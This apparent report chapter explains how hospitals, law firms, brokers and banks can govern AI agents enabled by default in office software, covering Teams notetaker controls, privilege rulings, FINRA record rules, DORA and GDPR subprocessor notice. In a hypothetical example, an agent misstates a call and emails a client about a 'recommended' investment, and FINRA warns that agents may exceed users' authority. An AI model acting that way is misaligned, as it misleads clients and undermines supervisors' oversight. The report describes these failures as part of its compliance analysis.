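The control is on by default. Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization* explains that Teams holds a detected notetaker in the lobby until someone admits it, even if the meeting's settings would let everyone straight in. Teams reminds that person of the risks first. Any presenter can admit the notetaker unless the administrator or organiser restricts who can, and Microsoft recommends allowing only organisers and co-organisers to do so.

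Because this feature is on by default, a hospital should have received its protection even if its IT department ignored the Message center all summer. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the feature, because Copilot also summarises meetings and competes with the tools Teams now flags.

Microsoft warns that Teams will miss some notetakers and may mistake a person for one. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Meetings to Block Third-Party Recording Bots* (2026) says that customers' reports and Microsoft's research should improve the accuracy, and that organisers can always eject a participant they do not recognise. The control covers only meetings that the organisation hosts. When the heart clinic's doctors join a meeting hosted by another hospital, that hospital's settings apply.

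An organiser can also admit a notetaker from the lobby by mistake. The liver specialists' organiser had left a former colleague on the invitation for over a year, and might have admitted a notetaker under the colleague's name. In August Microsoft (2026) announced a stricter option that automatically blocks every detected notetaker. The option is off by default, and Microsoft expected to finish rolling it out by the end of November.

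Automatic blocking suits a meeting about patients, but it would also shut out a notetaker that the hospital has approved from another supplier. Administrators can already apply the block to only some users. From January 2027 they should also be able to list the outside notetakers they allow, according to ChangePilot. Reports of detected notetakers are due in preview the same month and for general release in February. A hospital could use the reports to find out which departments rely on unapproved tools before it blocks anything.

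Microsoft is also working on controls for local agents, which run on an employee's computer instead of a supplier's servers. Mhungu (2026) noted in *Data Security & AI Report* in July that Microsoft's tools for finding and blocking these agents were still in preview. ChangePilot lists data loss prevention (DLP) for local agents as due in preview in January 2027 and for general release in March. Until then, a hospital that lets staff install their own software may have rules that keep a confidential file out of Copilot, but no equivalent Microsoft rules for an agent that a doctor has downloaded.

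## Law firms, client confidentiality and the Hill Dickinson restrictions

In early 2025 Hill Dickinson, a commercial law firm with more than a thousand staff in the UK and abroad, blocked general access to several unapproved AI tools after monitoring how much its employees used them. Staff chose these tools themselves, but one of them, the writing assistant Grammarly, also shows how a long-tolerated program can become an AI tool.

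### What Hill Dickinson counted

According to BBC News' *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use*, Hill Dickinson's chief technology officer told staff in an email that the firm had detected more than 32,000 hits to ChatGPT, more than 3,000 to the Chinese AI service DeepSeek and almost 50,000 to Grammarly over seven days in January and February. Much of this use broke the firm's AI policy.

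The BBC could not establish what a hit measured. Legal Futures' *Law firm plays down BBC story on restricting AI use* explained that each hit was a prompt, and that one person had probably entered many in a session. For a thousand staff, 32,000 prompts is about six each per working day. That could mean most of the firm asking an occasional question, or a hundred people using ChatGPT constantly. The explanation fits Grammarly less well, because Grammarly checks text as people write, without being prompted. The software may have generated some of its 50,000 hits automatically.

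For a law firm, the content staff put into AI tools matters more than how often they use them. Hill Dickinson's chief technology officer wrote of a significant increase in "uploading of files". Law Gazette reported that staff uploaded no client or internal files during the monitored week, while Global Legal Post's *Hill Dickinson restricts access to Gen AI tools* reported only that the firm was not aware of any such uploads. These accounts are compatible if staff uploaded public documents such as court judgments, but a count of prompts cannot show whether they did. Nobody has reported harm to a client.

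Hill Dickinson denied that it had banned AI. Its policy, which dated from September 2024, already required an approved case for using an AI platform, prohibited uploading client information and required staff to check the answers. According to Law Gazette, the firm restores access once it approves a use, and it had granted requests over the previous six months. The volume of prompts in January suggests that for some of that time the firm had the rule but did not block access to enforce it.

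The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was wary of the restriction. Stephen Almond, one of its executive directors, said firms should not outlaw AI and "drive staff to use it under the radar", but should offer AI tools that meet their policies and data protection duties. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, repeated a warning from December 2024 that a lack of digital skills could put firms and their clients at risk. Neither regulator announced action against the firm.

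A firm that relies on a default-on agent to follow Almond's advice still has to check that the agent meets its policies.

### A spelling checker that learned to write

Grammarly began as a spelling and grammar checker, and in 2023 it added generative AI that can draft and rewrite whole passages. A firm that had allowed it for catching typing errors could therefore acquire a drafting tool without buying anything. The reports on Hill Dickinson don't specify which functions its staff were using, but the firm listed Grammarly alongside two chatbots.

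The new functions may have changed the confidentiality risk less than they seem to. Grammarly already sent lawyers' text to its servers to check the commas, so a firm worried about where client documents go had reason to examine it years earlier. The larger change is to the work itself, because a lawyer can see what a corrected comma changes but may miss that a rewritten indemnity clause has a different legal effect.

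A firm that blocks web addresses can only allow or refuse Grammarly as a whole. If it approves particular uses instead, as Hill Dickinson's policy does, it can permit spelling checks on internal notes but refuse drafting on client contracts. An approval still goes out of date if the firm doesn't review it when the product changes.

### What professional rules require

In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) explained how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and lawyers must follow their state's rules, but most states base those rules on the ABA's model. A software update can affect at least four of the duties the opinion covers.

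The first duty is competence. Lawyers must have a reasonable, up-to-date understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become AI experts. A lawyer who learned in 2024 that Copilot summarises documents must update that understanding if Copilot can now also send messages.

The ABA advises lawyers to read a tool's terms, or consult someone who has, before they enter client information. If the tool learns from what users enter, lawyers need the client's informed consent first, and a general sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The ABA is concerned that such a tool could reveal one client's information to someone else, including a colleague in the same firm who should not have it. An office agent whose supplier promises not to train on customer data probably doesn't trigger this consent requirement, but the firm still has to know about the promise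 and notice when it changes.

The duty of communication requires lawyers to answer truthfully if a client asks whether they used AI, and to disclose its use if the engagement terms require it. This is difficult when the lawyers don't know whether they have used it. A partner who tells a client in March that the firm uses no AI on its documents could be wrong by May because of a setting in Excel.

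Supervision falls mainly on the firm's managers, who must set a clear policy, train staff and make reasonable efforts to see that people follow it. They must also oversee work the firm gives to outside suppliers. If an agent arrives in a default update and the IT department does nothing, the firm has accepted it without a decision by the partners who owe these duties.

Later rules have focused on errors in court papers. New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, requires lawyers to confirm that their submissions contain no fabricated citations (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*). In England and Wales, the SRA's code requires solicitors to keep clients' affairs confidential unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure. Neither rule makes an exception for software that was turned on automatically.

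Clients can also demand more than the professional rules do. Large companies often give their law firms written guidelines, and some of these forbid using AI on the company's work without prior consent. A firm can therefore meet every professional duty and still break its contract with a client.

### Confidentiality and privilege

Confidentiality is a lawyer's duty not to reveal a client's information. Privilege is a right to withhold certain communications from a court or an opponent. A firm can breach confidentiality without losing privilege, so an unwanted AI agent raises two separate legal questions. US courts began to answer the privilege question in 2026.

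The best-known ruling concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defences. He entered information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them, but they had not asked him to use Claude. The FBI seized the documents when it arrested him.

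Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that prosecutors could read documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude. US attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Whether Heppner had used Claude for the purpose of getting legal advice was, Rakoff found, a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have counted as their agent. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

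Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument because the lawyers had not requested the documents and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner wrote them.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. The question is a good test of Rakoff's point about confidentiality, since a translation service might have the same privacy policy as a chatbot. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the ruling, because a client who uses a translator is trying to talk to a lawyer, whereas Heppner was consulting the software. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result for roughly that reason.

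Four civil courts have protected material that people made with AI tools. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her AI materials. The ruling came on 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the judge reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent. A Colorado court reached a similar result in March.

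The Texas Business Court extended this protection to a company with lawyers. In *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive*, decided on 3 June, the judge privately reviewed a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations and ruled that they could qualify as work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", so a lawyer did not have to type the prompts. The judge still ordered the company to produce pages that were not work product and to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT. The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena that asked OpenAI for a litigant's whole account.

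The facts explain part of the difference between the civil cases and Heppner's, and Lee and colleagues think they explain most of it. But Rakoff also expressly disagreed with an earlier New York federal decision that had protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction. No appeal court has resolved that disagreement in these cases.

None of these rulings concerns an agent supplied under a business contract. Herrick's *Navigating Litigation Privilege Risk in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Rakoff did not address enterprise tools, which may be closed to outsiders. A business contract would answer his objection to Anthropic's consumer terms, but not his objection that Claude is not a lawyer. Sidley Austin's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) warns that discussions of legal strategy do not become privileged because they take place in a company's internal tool, even a confidential one.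 A sales manager who asks Copilot whether a contract is illegal, without involving the company's lawyers, may be creating evidence the other side can use.

A law firm's own lawyers are in a much stronger position, because the work-product doctrine exists to protect notes that a lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. When an agent appears in a firm's software, the main danger is therefore probably that the firm will break a promise about who or what may handle the documents, rather than that it will lose privilege.

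Law firms may also have to disclose some AI records to the opposing party. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. If a firm's document system gains an agent that can select files, the firm needs to decide whether to keep the prompts before an expert's team uses the agent.

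### Court orders that restrict AI

Client guidelines are usually private, but US courts have written similar restrictions on AI into protective orders, which govern how each side in a lawsuit handles the other's confidential documents. These orders show what such restrictions can require of a firm.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, the Colorado case, the court protected an employee's litigation preparation but made him name any AI tool he had used with his former employer's confidential information. It also changed the protective order. The text, reproduced by Kirkland & Ellis (2026), bars both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract meets several conditions:

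- The provider may not store or use the information to train or improve its model.
- It may pass the information to another company only where this is essential to the service, and that company must accept equally protective terms.
- It must delete the information on request.

The court recognised that its order rules out most free and cheap tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*. A law firm's office suite has a better chance of qualifying. But suppose a firm checks Copilot against the order while Copilot uses only models that Microsoft runs, and a new default then sends text to Anthropic. The firm would have to repeat its check, and the other side could argue that sending the text to Anthropic is not "essential", since Copilot's ordinary functions work without Claude.

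A Kansas judge chose a different condition in *Jeffries v. Harcros*, a chemical injury case. Mealey's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026) reports that anyone who wants to use an AI tool on discovery material must first give written notice. When an agent starts working by default, the firm has no natural moment to send that notice.

On 2 December 2026, another Kansas judge decided what counts as submitting a document to an AI tool. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, kept the company's confidential files on his own hard drive and gave Codex, an OpenAI agent, access to the folder. The protective order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting them to an AI tool. He had not done so, but argued that he had uploaded nothing.

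*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the judge ruled that giving the agent access amounted to submission. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files out of the agent's reach and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman had admitted that he could not certify what happened to copies in the provider's backup systems. A law firm can't inspect those systems either, and would have to rely on its contract with the provider.

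This reasoning matters for agents that arrive in updates because they often receive access to existing folders, so nobody needs to upload a file. But Tillman set up the workspace himself and conceded that it had reviewed an expert's report. A firm that never noticed a new default could argue that it submitted nothing, particularly if the agent never opened the files. That argument would be harder to make for a firm that had received a notice. People chose to use the tool in each of the cases described here, including Hill Dickinson's, so none involved a law-firm breach caused by a default update.

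### One client who has not consented

Suppose a law firm in Leeds has 60 lawyers and 300 clients. One client, a bank, requires its written consent before any AI tool processes its documents. The firm's document system then adds an agent, on by default, that can search every file its user can open. The nine lawyers who work for the bank also work for other clients.

The administrator can leave the agent on for everyone, turn it off for everyone or choose who gets it. If it stays on, a lawyer who asks for examples of a guarantee clause may receive one from the bank's loan agreement, which would break the firm's promise. If the administrator turns it off for everyone, 299 clients lose whatever benefit it brings because of a term in one contract.

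Turning the agent off for the nine lawyers who work for the bank does not fully enforce the bank's restriction, which applies to its documents no matter who opens them. A tenth lawyer who has never worked for the bank but can open its folders may still retrieve its documents through the agent by accident. The nine lawyers also lose the agent for their other clients.

To follow the restriction, the firm has to separate the bank's material wherever it is kept.

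| Material | How to keep the agent out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Case folders | Put them on restricted sites that the agent cannot search | Someone saves a copy elsewhere |
| Email | Label the bank's messages and block the agent from using that label | A lawyer forgets the label, or the rule fails |
| Calendar | Keep confidential details out of invitations | The subject line names a secret takeover |
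| Meetings | Turn off AI transcription and keep notetakers out | Another firm hosts the meeting under its own settings |
| Standard documents | Remove the bank's wording before adding them to a shared library | Older templates still contain it |

Email is likely to be the hardest material to separate by client, since a lawyer's mailbox holds messages about different clients and one message may discuss two of them. Blocking rules also have to work, and they failed for sent mail during the Copilot fault of early 2026.

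Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) reports that a Delaware court opinion issued on 28 August 2026 showed how official board minutes differed from AI transcripts of the same meetings. If the Leeds firm's meeting software began transcribing by default, it could produce a second, uncorrected account of a discussion of the bank's plans, which an opponent might later request.

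Before it separates anything, the firm has to know which clients' terms restrict AI. That may mean reading 300 engagement letters and recording the restrictions where the IT department can find them. The firm also has to know what each client means by AI, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. A ban written with ChatGPT in mind might, read literally, cover the spelling checker and the spam filter.

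The firm could seek the bank's consent to the agent as well, but should turn the agent off until the bank replies. The request should name the companies and functions involved. If the bank agreed to Copilot when Microsoft ran all its models, that consent may not extend to Claude, which is due to become active on 9 December for UK tenants that have made no choice.

If the firm discovers the agent only after a month, it should turn the agent off and check the log. If the log shows that the agent never opened the bank's files, whether the firm breached its contract depends on the wording. A term against "processing" documents may not cover mere access, but a term against giving AI tools access would. If the agent did open the files, the firm will probably have to tell the bank, even if no outsider saw them and they are still privileged.

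## Brokers and banks that must supervise and record what agents do

Like law firms, brokers are concerned about what an agent reads, but they must also worry about what it writes. US brokerage firms must keep copies of their business messages and have someone senior supervise those messages. If an update adds an agent that can email clients, these duties apply from its first message, even if nobody at the firm has noticed the agent.

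The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees, regulates these firms. It published advice or observations on agents three times between December 2025 and December 2026. The binding rules behind that advice are older and apply to any technology.

### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA first gave generative AI its own section in the oversight report it released on 9 December 2025. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) found the advice on monitoring much more specific than the previous year's. The advice now covered logging prompts and outputs, and recording which model version the firm used and when.

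FINRA's *GenAI* section warns that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the user's authority or intentions, and take so many steps that their results are hard to trace. Suppose a broker asks an agent to remind a client about a missing form. The agent finds an old note about a new fund and offers the client a meeting to discuss it. If the client later complains, the broker's supervisor must work out which note the agent read and why it acted on it.

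FINRA adds that general-purpose agents may lack knowledge of the industry. This matters for office software because suppliers build it for many industries. An agent might write to a client that a fund is safe, which a trained broker would know not to do.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, described six kinds of agent that firms were beginning to explore in January 2026, from agents that answer questions to agents that execute trades. Firms would have to choose most of these deliberately, since a trading agent, for example, would not arrive unnoticed in a software update.

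Neither text discusses agents that an existing supplier adds in an update. FINRA comes closest by suggesting that firms check whether their cybersecurity programmes cover suppliers' use of generative AI. Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025) concludes that firms may need to do more to investigate and monitor that use. FINRA also says it is important to consider the rules before testing and deploying a tool. When an agent is on by default, a firm can consider the rules first only if it reads the supplier's notice in time and turns the agent off.

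FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, double the share a year earlier. The true share may be higher, because firms can report only the tools they know they have.

FINRA's new report suggests firmer controls, such as giving agents narrow access, keeping them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, logging their activity in detail, and deciding who has the authority to shut them down. This advice is hard to apply to office agents. Copilot Cowork, for example, can work in a browser with the employee's existing sign-ins, which for a broker probably include a trading platform. To follow FINRA's suggestion, a firm would have to block such sites or turn off browser use before giving Cowork to its brokers.

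### Which duties are binding

FINRA's 2026 report lists questions about agents that firms "may wish to consider." Ruppert writes that the post creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. A firm therefore doesn't break a rule merely by ignoring the suggestions, but it may find it hard to defend weaker arrangements of its own.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed for its business. The firm must have written procedures for reviewing correspondence with clients, and must assign the review to a registered principal, who is a qualified supervisor. The principal doesn't have to read everything, because the firm can choose which messages to review according to risk. But an agent may increase the number of messages. If brokers send three times as many emails, a principal who keeps checking one in twenty has three times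 as many to read.

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Firms must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or with an audit trail that records every change.

ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* points to Rule 30 of the SEC's Regulation S-P, which requires written policies on administrative, technical and physical safeguards for customer information. Under amendments the SEC adopted in 2024, a firm must also notify customers of certain breaches within 30 days of learning of them and make sure its suppliers report breaches to it within 72 hours.

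FINRA reminded firms in a 2021 notice on outsourcing that they remain responsible for work they give to suppliers. A broker therefore could not excuse a missing record by saying that Microsoft had chosen the default setting.

These duties make a late review riskier for a broker than for a hospital, which has no fixed deadline under HIPAA for reviewing an agent. A broker that takes 40 days to do so must still keep every business message the agent sent during those 40 days.

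### An agent that summarises a call and writes to the client

Suppose an update to the meeting software at a brokerage firm in Ohio adds an agent, on by default, that summarises calls and emails the client afterwards. The next day, a retired teacher asks a broker whether to move $80,000 from a bond fund to a share fund, and the broker promises to look into it. The agent wrongly records in its summary that the broker recommended the move, then emails the client a list of next steps for "the recommended switch".

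The error matters because US brokers owe ordinary customers particular duties when recommending an investment, including acting in the customer's best interest. The broker made no recommendation on the call, but the client now has an email from the firm that seems to contain one.

The firm has to decide what to keep and who should check it.

| Output | Is it a business record? | Who supervises it |
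|---|---|---|
| Email to the client | Yes | A principal, under the firm's procedures for reviewing correspondence |
| The same text sent to more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days | Yes | A principal, who usually has to approve it before anyone sends it |
| Summary shared with colleagues | Probably, as an internal message about the firm's business | A principal, under the procedures for internal messages |
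| Summary that only the broker sees | Unclear, but the firm should keep it if it is the only note of the advice | Whoever reviews the broker's advice |
| Transcript of the call | Unclear, since US brokers generally don't have to record ordinary calls | The firm has to assign someone |
| Prompts and the log of what the agent did | Depends on the content, though FINRA suggests considering storage | The firm has to assign someone |

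The third and fourth rows may describe the same file. A private summary becomes an internal message if the broker forwards it to an assistant, and the firm can't rely on the broker to reclassify it. Keeping all the summaries is simpler, though it gives the firm more customer information to protect.

The second row shows how an agent could inadvertently change which rules apply. If the agent adds the same paragraph about the bond market to every follow-up, 30 clients might receive it in a month. FINRA's rules treat a message to that many ordinary investors as a retail communication, which generally needs advance approval. It is debatable whether one shared paragraph makes 30 different emails a single communication. A firm can avoid the question by preventing the agent from adding market commentary.

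The firm has to supervise the broker, so a principal must still review a sample of sent emails even if the broker approves each one before it goes out. The broker might catch the word "recommended", but brokers approving their own emails doesn't count as supervision by the firm. The agent should also be set up to mark the emails it writes, so that the principal can check more of those in the first few weeks.

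The agent may also improve the firm's records. A broker's handwritten note of the call might read "bonds to shares?", which would be little use in a dispute a year later. A transcript would show what the broker promised. Morgan Stanley introduced a tool in 2024 that writes notes of client meetings if the client agrees, according to InvestmentNews' *Follow the rules, ask questions when using gen AI, Finra tells firms*. Morgan Stanley chose that tool and could prepare for it, whereas the firm in Ohio had at most a day to prepare.

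### What fails without retention

If an agent sends an email from a broker's ordinary mailbox, the firm's existing archive will probably capture it. The firm is more likely to lose summaries and transcripts, because an update can store them somewhere the archive doesn't cover.

Suppose the broker notices the mistake on Wednesday and deletes the summary. On Friday, the compliance officer discovers the agent and turns on retention. The setting will protect later summaries but won't necessarily recover the deleted one. If the client moves the money, loses some of it and complains, the firm will have the email about a recommendation but no document showing where the idea came from.

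Gaps in the archive also weaken supervision. Many firms use software to search archived messages for risky phrases, but it can search only what the archive has captured. The principal might review the brokers' email every week and never see an agent's summary.

The safest order is to turn the agent off, set up and test record retention, and then turn the agent on for a few brokers. Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* describes a useful test from FINRA, in which a firm simulates a regulatory examination and asks its archiving supplier to produce records. Global Relay sells archiving, so it has an interest in the subject, but the test is easy to do. The firm in Ohio could hold a mock client call and ask for the email, summary and transcript a week later.

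Sometimes a firm can't follow this order because the supplier releases its controls late, as Microsoft did with its retention tool for Cowork. A broker that started using Cowork on the day of its general release could not yet use that tool to enforce the three-year minimum.

### Fines for missing messages

Regulators have imposed large fines for missing messages in cases unrelated to AI. In September 2022 the SEC announced that 16 Wall Street firms would pay more than $1.1 billion in total for failing to keep business messages that staff had sent by text and messaging app on personal devices. The SEC did not have to show that any customer had lost money, because failing to keep the records was itself a violation.

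Those employees used channels their firms didn't control, so the cases are closer to shadow AI than to a supplied agent. The Ohio example is more like another FINRA finding, reported by Global Relay, that some firms had failed to archive and review non-email messages on channels they had approved. An agent in approved meeting software could cause the same failure.

FINRA mentions no disciplinary case over an AI feature that was on by default, either in its 2026 section on generative AI or in Ruppert's post. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, since neither text was meant to list cases.

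### Turning duties into settings

A compliance officer who knows the rules still has to find the relevant settings in Copilot. *Copilot Admin Toggles*, part of a public project called FSI-CopilotGov, lists the main settings for financial firms, with Microsoft's default for each and suggested positions for three levels of caution. It is an unsigned page on GitHub, a site for sharing software and documents. It carries a disclaimer that it is not legal, regulatory or compliance advice, and it shows no regulator's endorsement. A firm can use it to choose which settings to review, but should confirm the details with Microsoft.

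A broker could match its duties to the settings in this way.

| Duty | Setting | Default in April 2026 | Suggested position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Who can use agents | All users | Approved groups only |
| Supervision | Review of the agent registry | Available | Every month, or every week for higher-risk uses |
| Records | Retention for Copilot Pages and Notebooks | Not automatic | On |
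| Customer data | Web search | On | Off, though the middle level allows documented exceptions |
| Suppliers | Anthropic's Claude models | On for most customers outside the EU, EFTA and UK | Record a decision; for higher-risk uses, off unless the firm approves an exception |

The third row is the most important for the Ohio firm. Copilot Pages and Notebooks are shared documents that staff can create from Copilot's answers, and creating them is enabled by default. They are stored in a separate part of SharePoint, so a retention rule that covers only email and OneDrive would miss them. If the broker saves a call summary to a Copilot Page, the firm may have a business record that no retention rule covers. According to the inventory, placing these files on legal hold, which stops anyone deleting them during a dispute, takes manual work for each user.

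The inventory also went out of date quickly. In April 2026 it listed Cowork as on for licensed users, which stopped being true in June. The entry for Claude will be wrong for many European and UK customers after the change due on 9 December. The page recommends checking the settings every month, which seems about right.

Firms need more than correct settings to meet their duties to supervise and record what agents do. An administrator can limit agents to approved groups in a few minutes, but the firm still has to name the principal who reviews what those groups send.

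### US bank guidance that leaves agents out

Banks already have a method for checking software that produces estimates, such as credit scores. Under guidance issued in 2011, US regulators expected banks to test these models, have other staff challenge them and monitor the results. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on this guidance.

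On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the earlier guidance on model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance discusses models that banks buy from suppliers, so it may help with a supplier's credit model, but it doesn't cover an agent in the bank's mail program. It is also not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

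Despite the exclusion, banks can't ignore agents. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes the next sentence of the guidance, which tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for tools it doesn't cover. A reasonable argument for this approach is that a bank can test a credit model by comparing its predictions with the loans that customers failed to repay, but has no similar way to test whether an agent's emails were appropriate. However, the instruction gives little help to a small bank without a specialist.

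The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, including ordinary AI tools. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. Its 16 topics, which include suppliers, show banks what examiners may ask about.

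OCC (2026) suggests classifying an agent by the harm it could do, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, giving less weight to how advanced the model is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Classifying tools by what they have authority to do is a good way to assess software updates. Suppose a bank approves a tool that drafts emails, and the supplier later lets it send them. The supplier may keep the same model and describe the update as a small convenience. A bank that classified tools by model would then miss that the tool has authority it didn't have when the bank approved it.

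In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners had started raising AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September. A bank that answers examiners from its purchasing records could leave out AI features that suppliers added later.

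Federal agencies decided to keep agents outside their guidance, but some state attorneys general want Congress to move the opposite way, toward firmer rules, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Guidance on managing third-party risk, which covers suppliers, may also change. OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists a proposal dated 11 September.

### The EU's binding rules on technology suppliers

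The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, investment firms, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers technology in general, so it applies to AI agents in office software.

DORA comes closer than the US rules to requiring review before a change. It requires firms to record, test, assess and approve changes to their technology systems in a controlled way. It is less clear how a bank in Frankfurt can do this when Microsoft changes a service that thousands of customers share, because the bank can't keep the old version. But the bank controls the setting, so someone there can assess the agent and approve leaving it on. If nobody does, the bank will struggle to show that it controlled the change.

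The law also requires a bank's contract to name the regions or countries where the supplier will process data, and to make the supplier give advance notice if it plans to change them. This would have mattered in May 2026, when some EU customers received Claude in Excel by default with processing outside the EU Data Boundary. A notice in the Message center might satisfy the duty to notify, but the bank would still have to get it to the people who manage the contract.

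The strictest requirements apply to services that support a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. EU rules on subcontracting require suppliers of these services to give notice of important changes and to wait until the bank approves them or the objection period ends. A new AI subprocessor could be such a change.

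Much depends on how the bank classifies Copilot. If staff use it to tidy up minutes, the bank can reasonably decide that it supports nothing critical. That decision may no longer be right if the payments team later starts relying on an agent to sort urgent customer instructions. The bank has to notice this change in its staff's work itself, because no supplier will announce it.

EU supervisors also oversee the largest suppliers directly. In November 2025 they put Microsoft's Irish subsidiary on their first list of critical technology providers. They can inspect these companies and make recommendations about risks to the financial system. They don't approve individual features, so the bank in Frankfurt still has to decide whether an agent may write to its customers.

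## Contracts and review for features added after purchase

EU rules can make a supplier wait until a bank has approved an important new subcontractor. Most hospitals and law firms have no comparable rule. After signing, they can refuse changes only as far as data protection law, the supplier's standard contract and the software's settings allow. In practice, they rely mostly on the settings.

### The right to object to a new subprocessor

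The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a controller, and a company that handles the data for it a processor. A hospital that uses Microsoft 365 is the controller, and Microsoft is its processor. Under Article 28(2), a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. If that authorisation is general and doesn't name a particular company, the processor must tell the controller about each planned addition or replacement so that the controller can object.

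Article 28(2) does not specify a number of days, and SEQ Legal asks what an "opportunity to object" is. It could mean a veto or only a chance to leave. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed part of this in *Opinion 22/2024*. According to Alston & Bird, a controller that gave general authorisation should always have enough time to object. Where the law or contract requires specific authorisation, a processor must treat the controller's silence as a refusal. datenrecht.ch quotes the board as saying that the final decision on a subprocessor stays with the controller.

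Microsoft's contract relies on general authorisation, so a customer that ignores a notice accepts the new company. Anthropic uses the same approach with its direct customers. Its *Data Processing Addendum* gives them 15 days from the notice to object on reasonable privacy or security grounds. If they don't, Anthropic treats them as having consented.

### Notice periods in Microsoft's contract

In the April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum, Microsoft (2025) promised at least six months' notice before a new subprocessor could access customer data, which includes the text of emails and files. It promised 30 days' notice for other personal data. If the subprocessor supported a new product, Microsoft only had to give notice before the product became available.

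Microsoft gave customers 30 days' notice that it was adding Anthropic. Claude handles the text of documents and messages, so the six-month notice period seems to apply. In its documentation, Microsoft doesn't name the clause it relied on, but it describes Claude in Copilot as a "new offering", which may mean it relied on the rule for new products. That reading is a little strained, because Claude appeared inside Researcher, an agent customers already had. Microsoft could also argue that nobody had to give Anthropic any data, because administrators could switch Claude off.

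On 22 May 2026 Microsoft changed its Data Protection Addendum to match what it had already done. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026), Microsoft now promises 30 days' notice of subprocessors that support AI functions, and lets customers disable them until "at least 6 months after notice". Microsoft called the change a clarification, but PPC Land rightly objects that it creates a faster process for adding AI subprocessors, which the contract did not have before.

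The clause guarantees the option to block the company for at least six months, although PPC Land writes that the option expires then. Microsoft may keep the option available for longer, as it has with Claude, which administrators can still refuse a year after the first notice. But a hospital that refuses an AI company has no contractual promise that it can keep refusing after six months.

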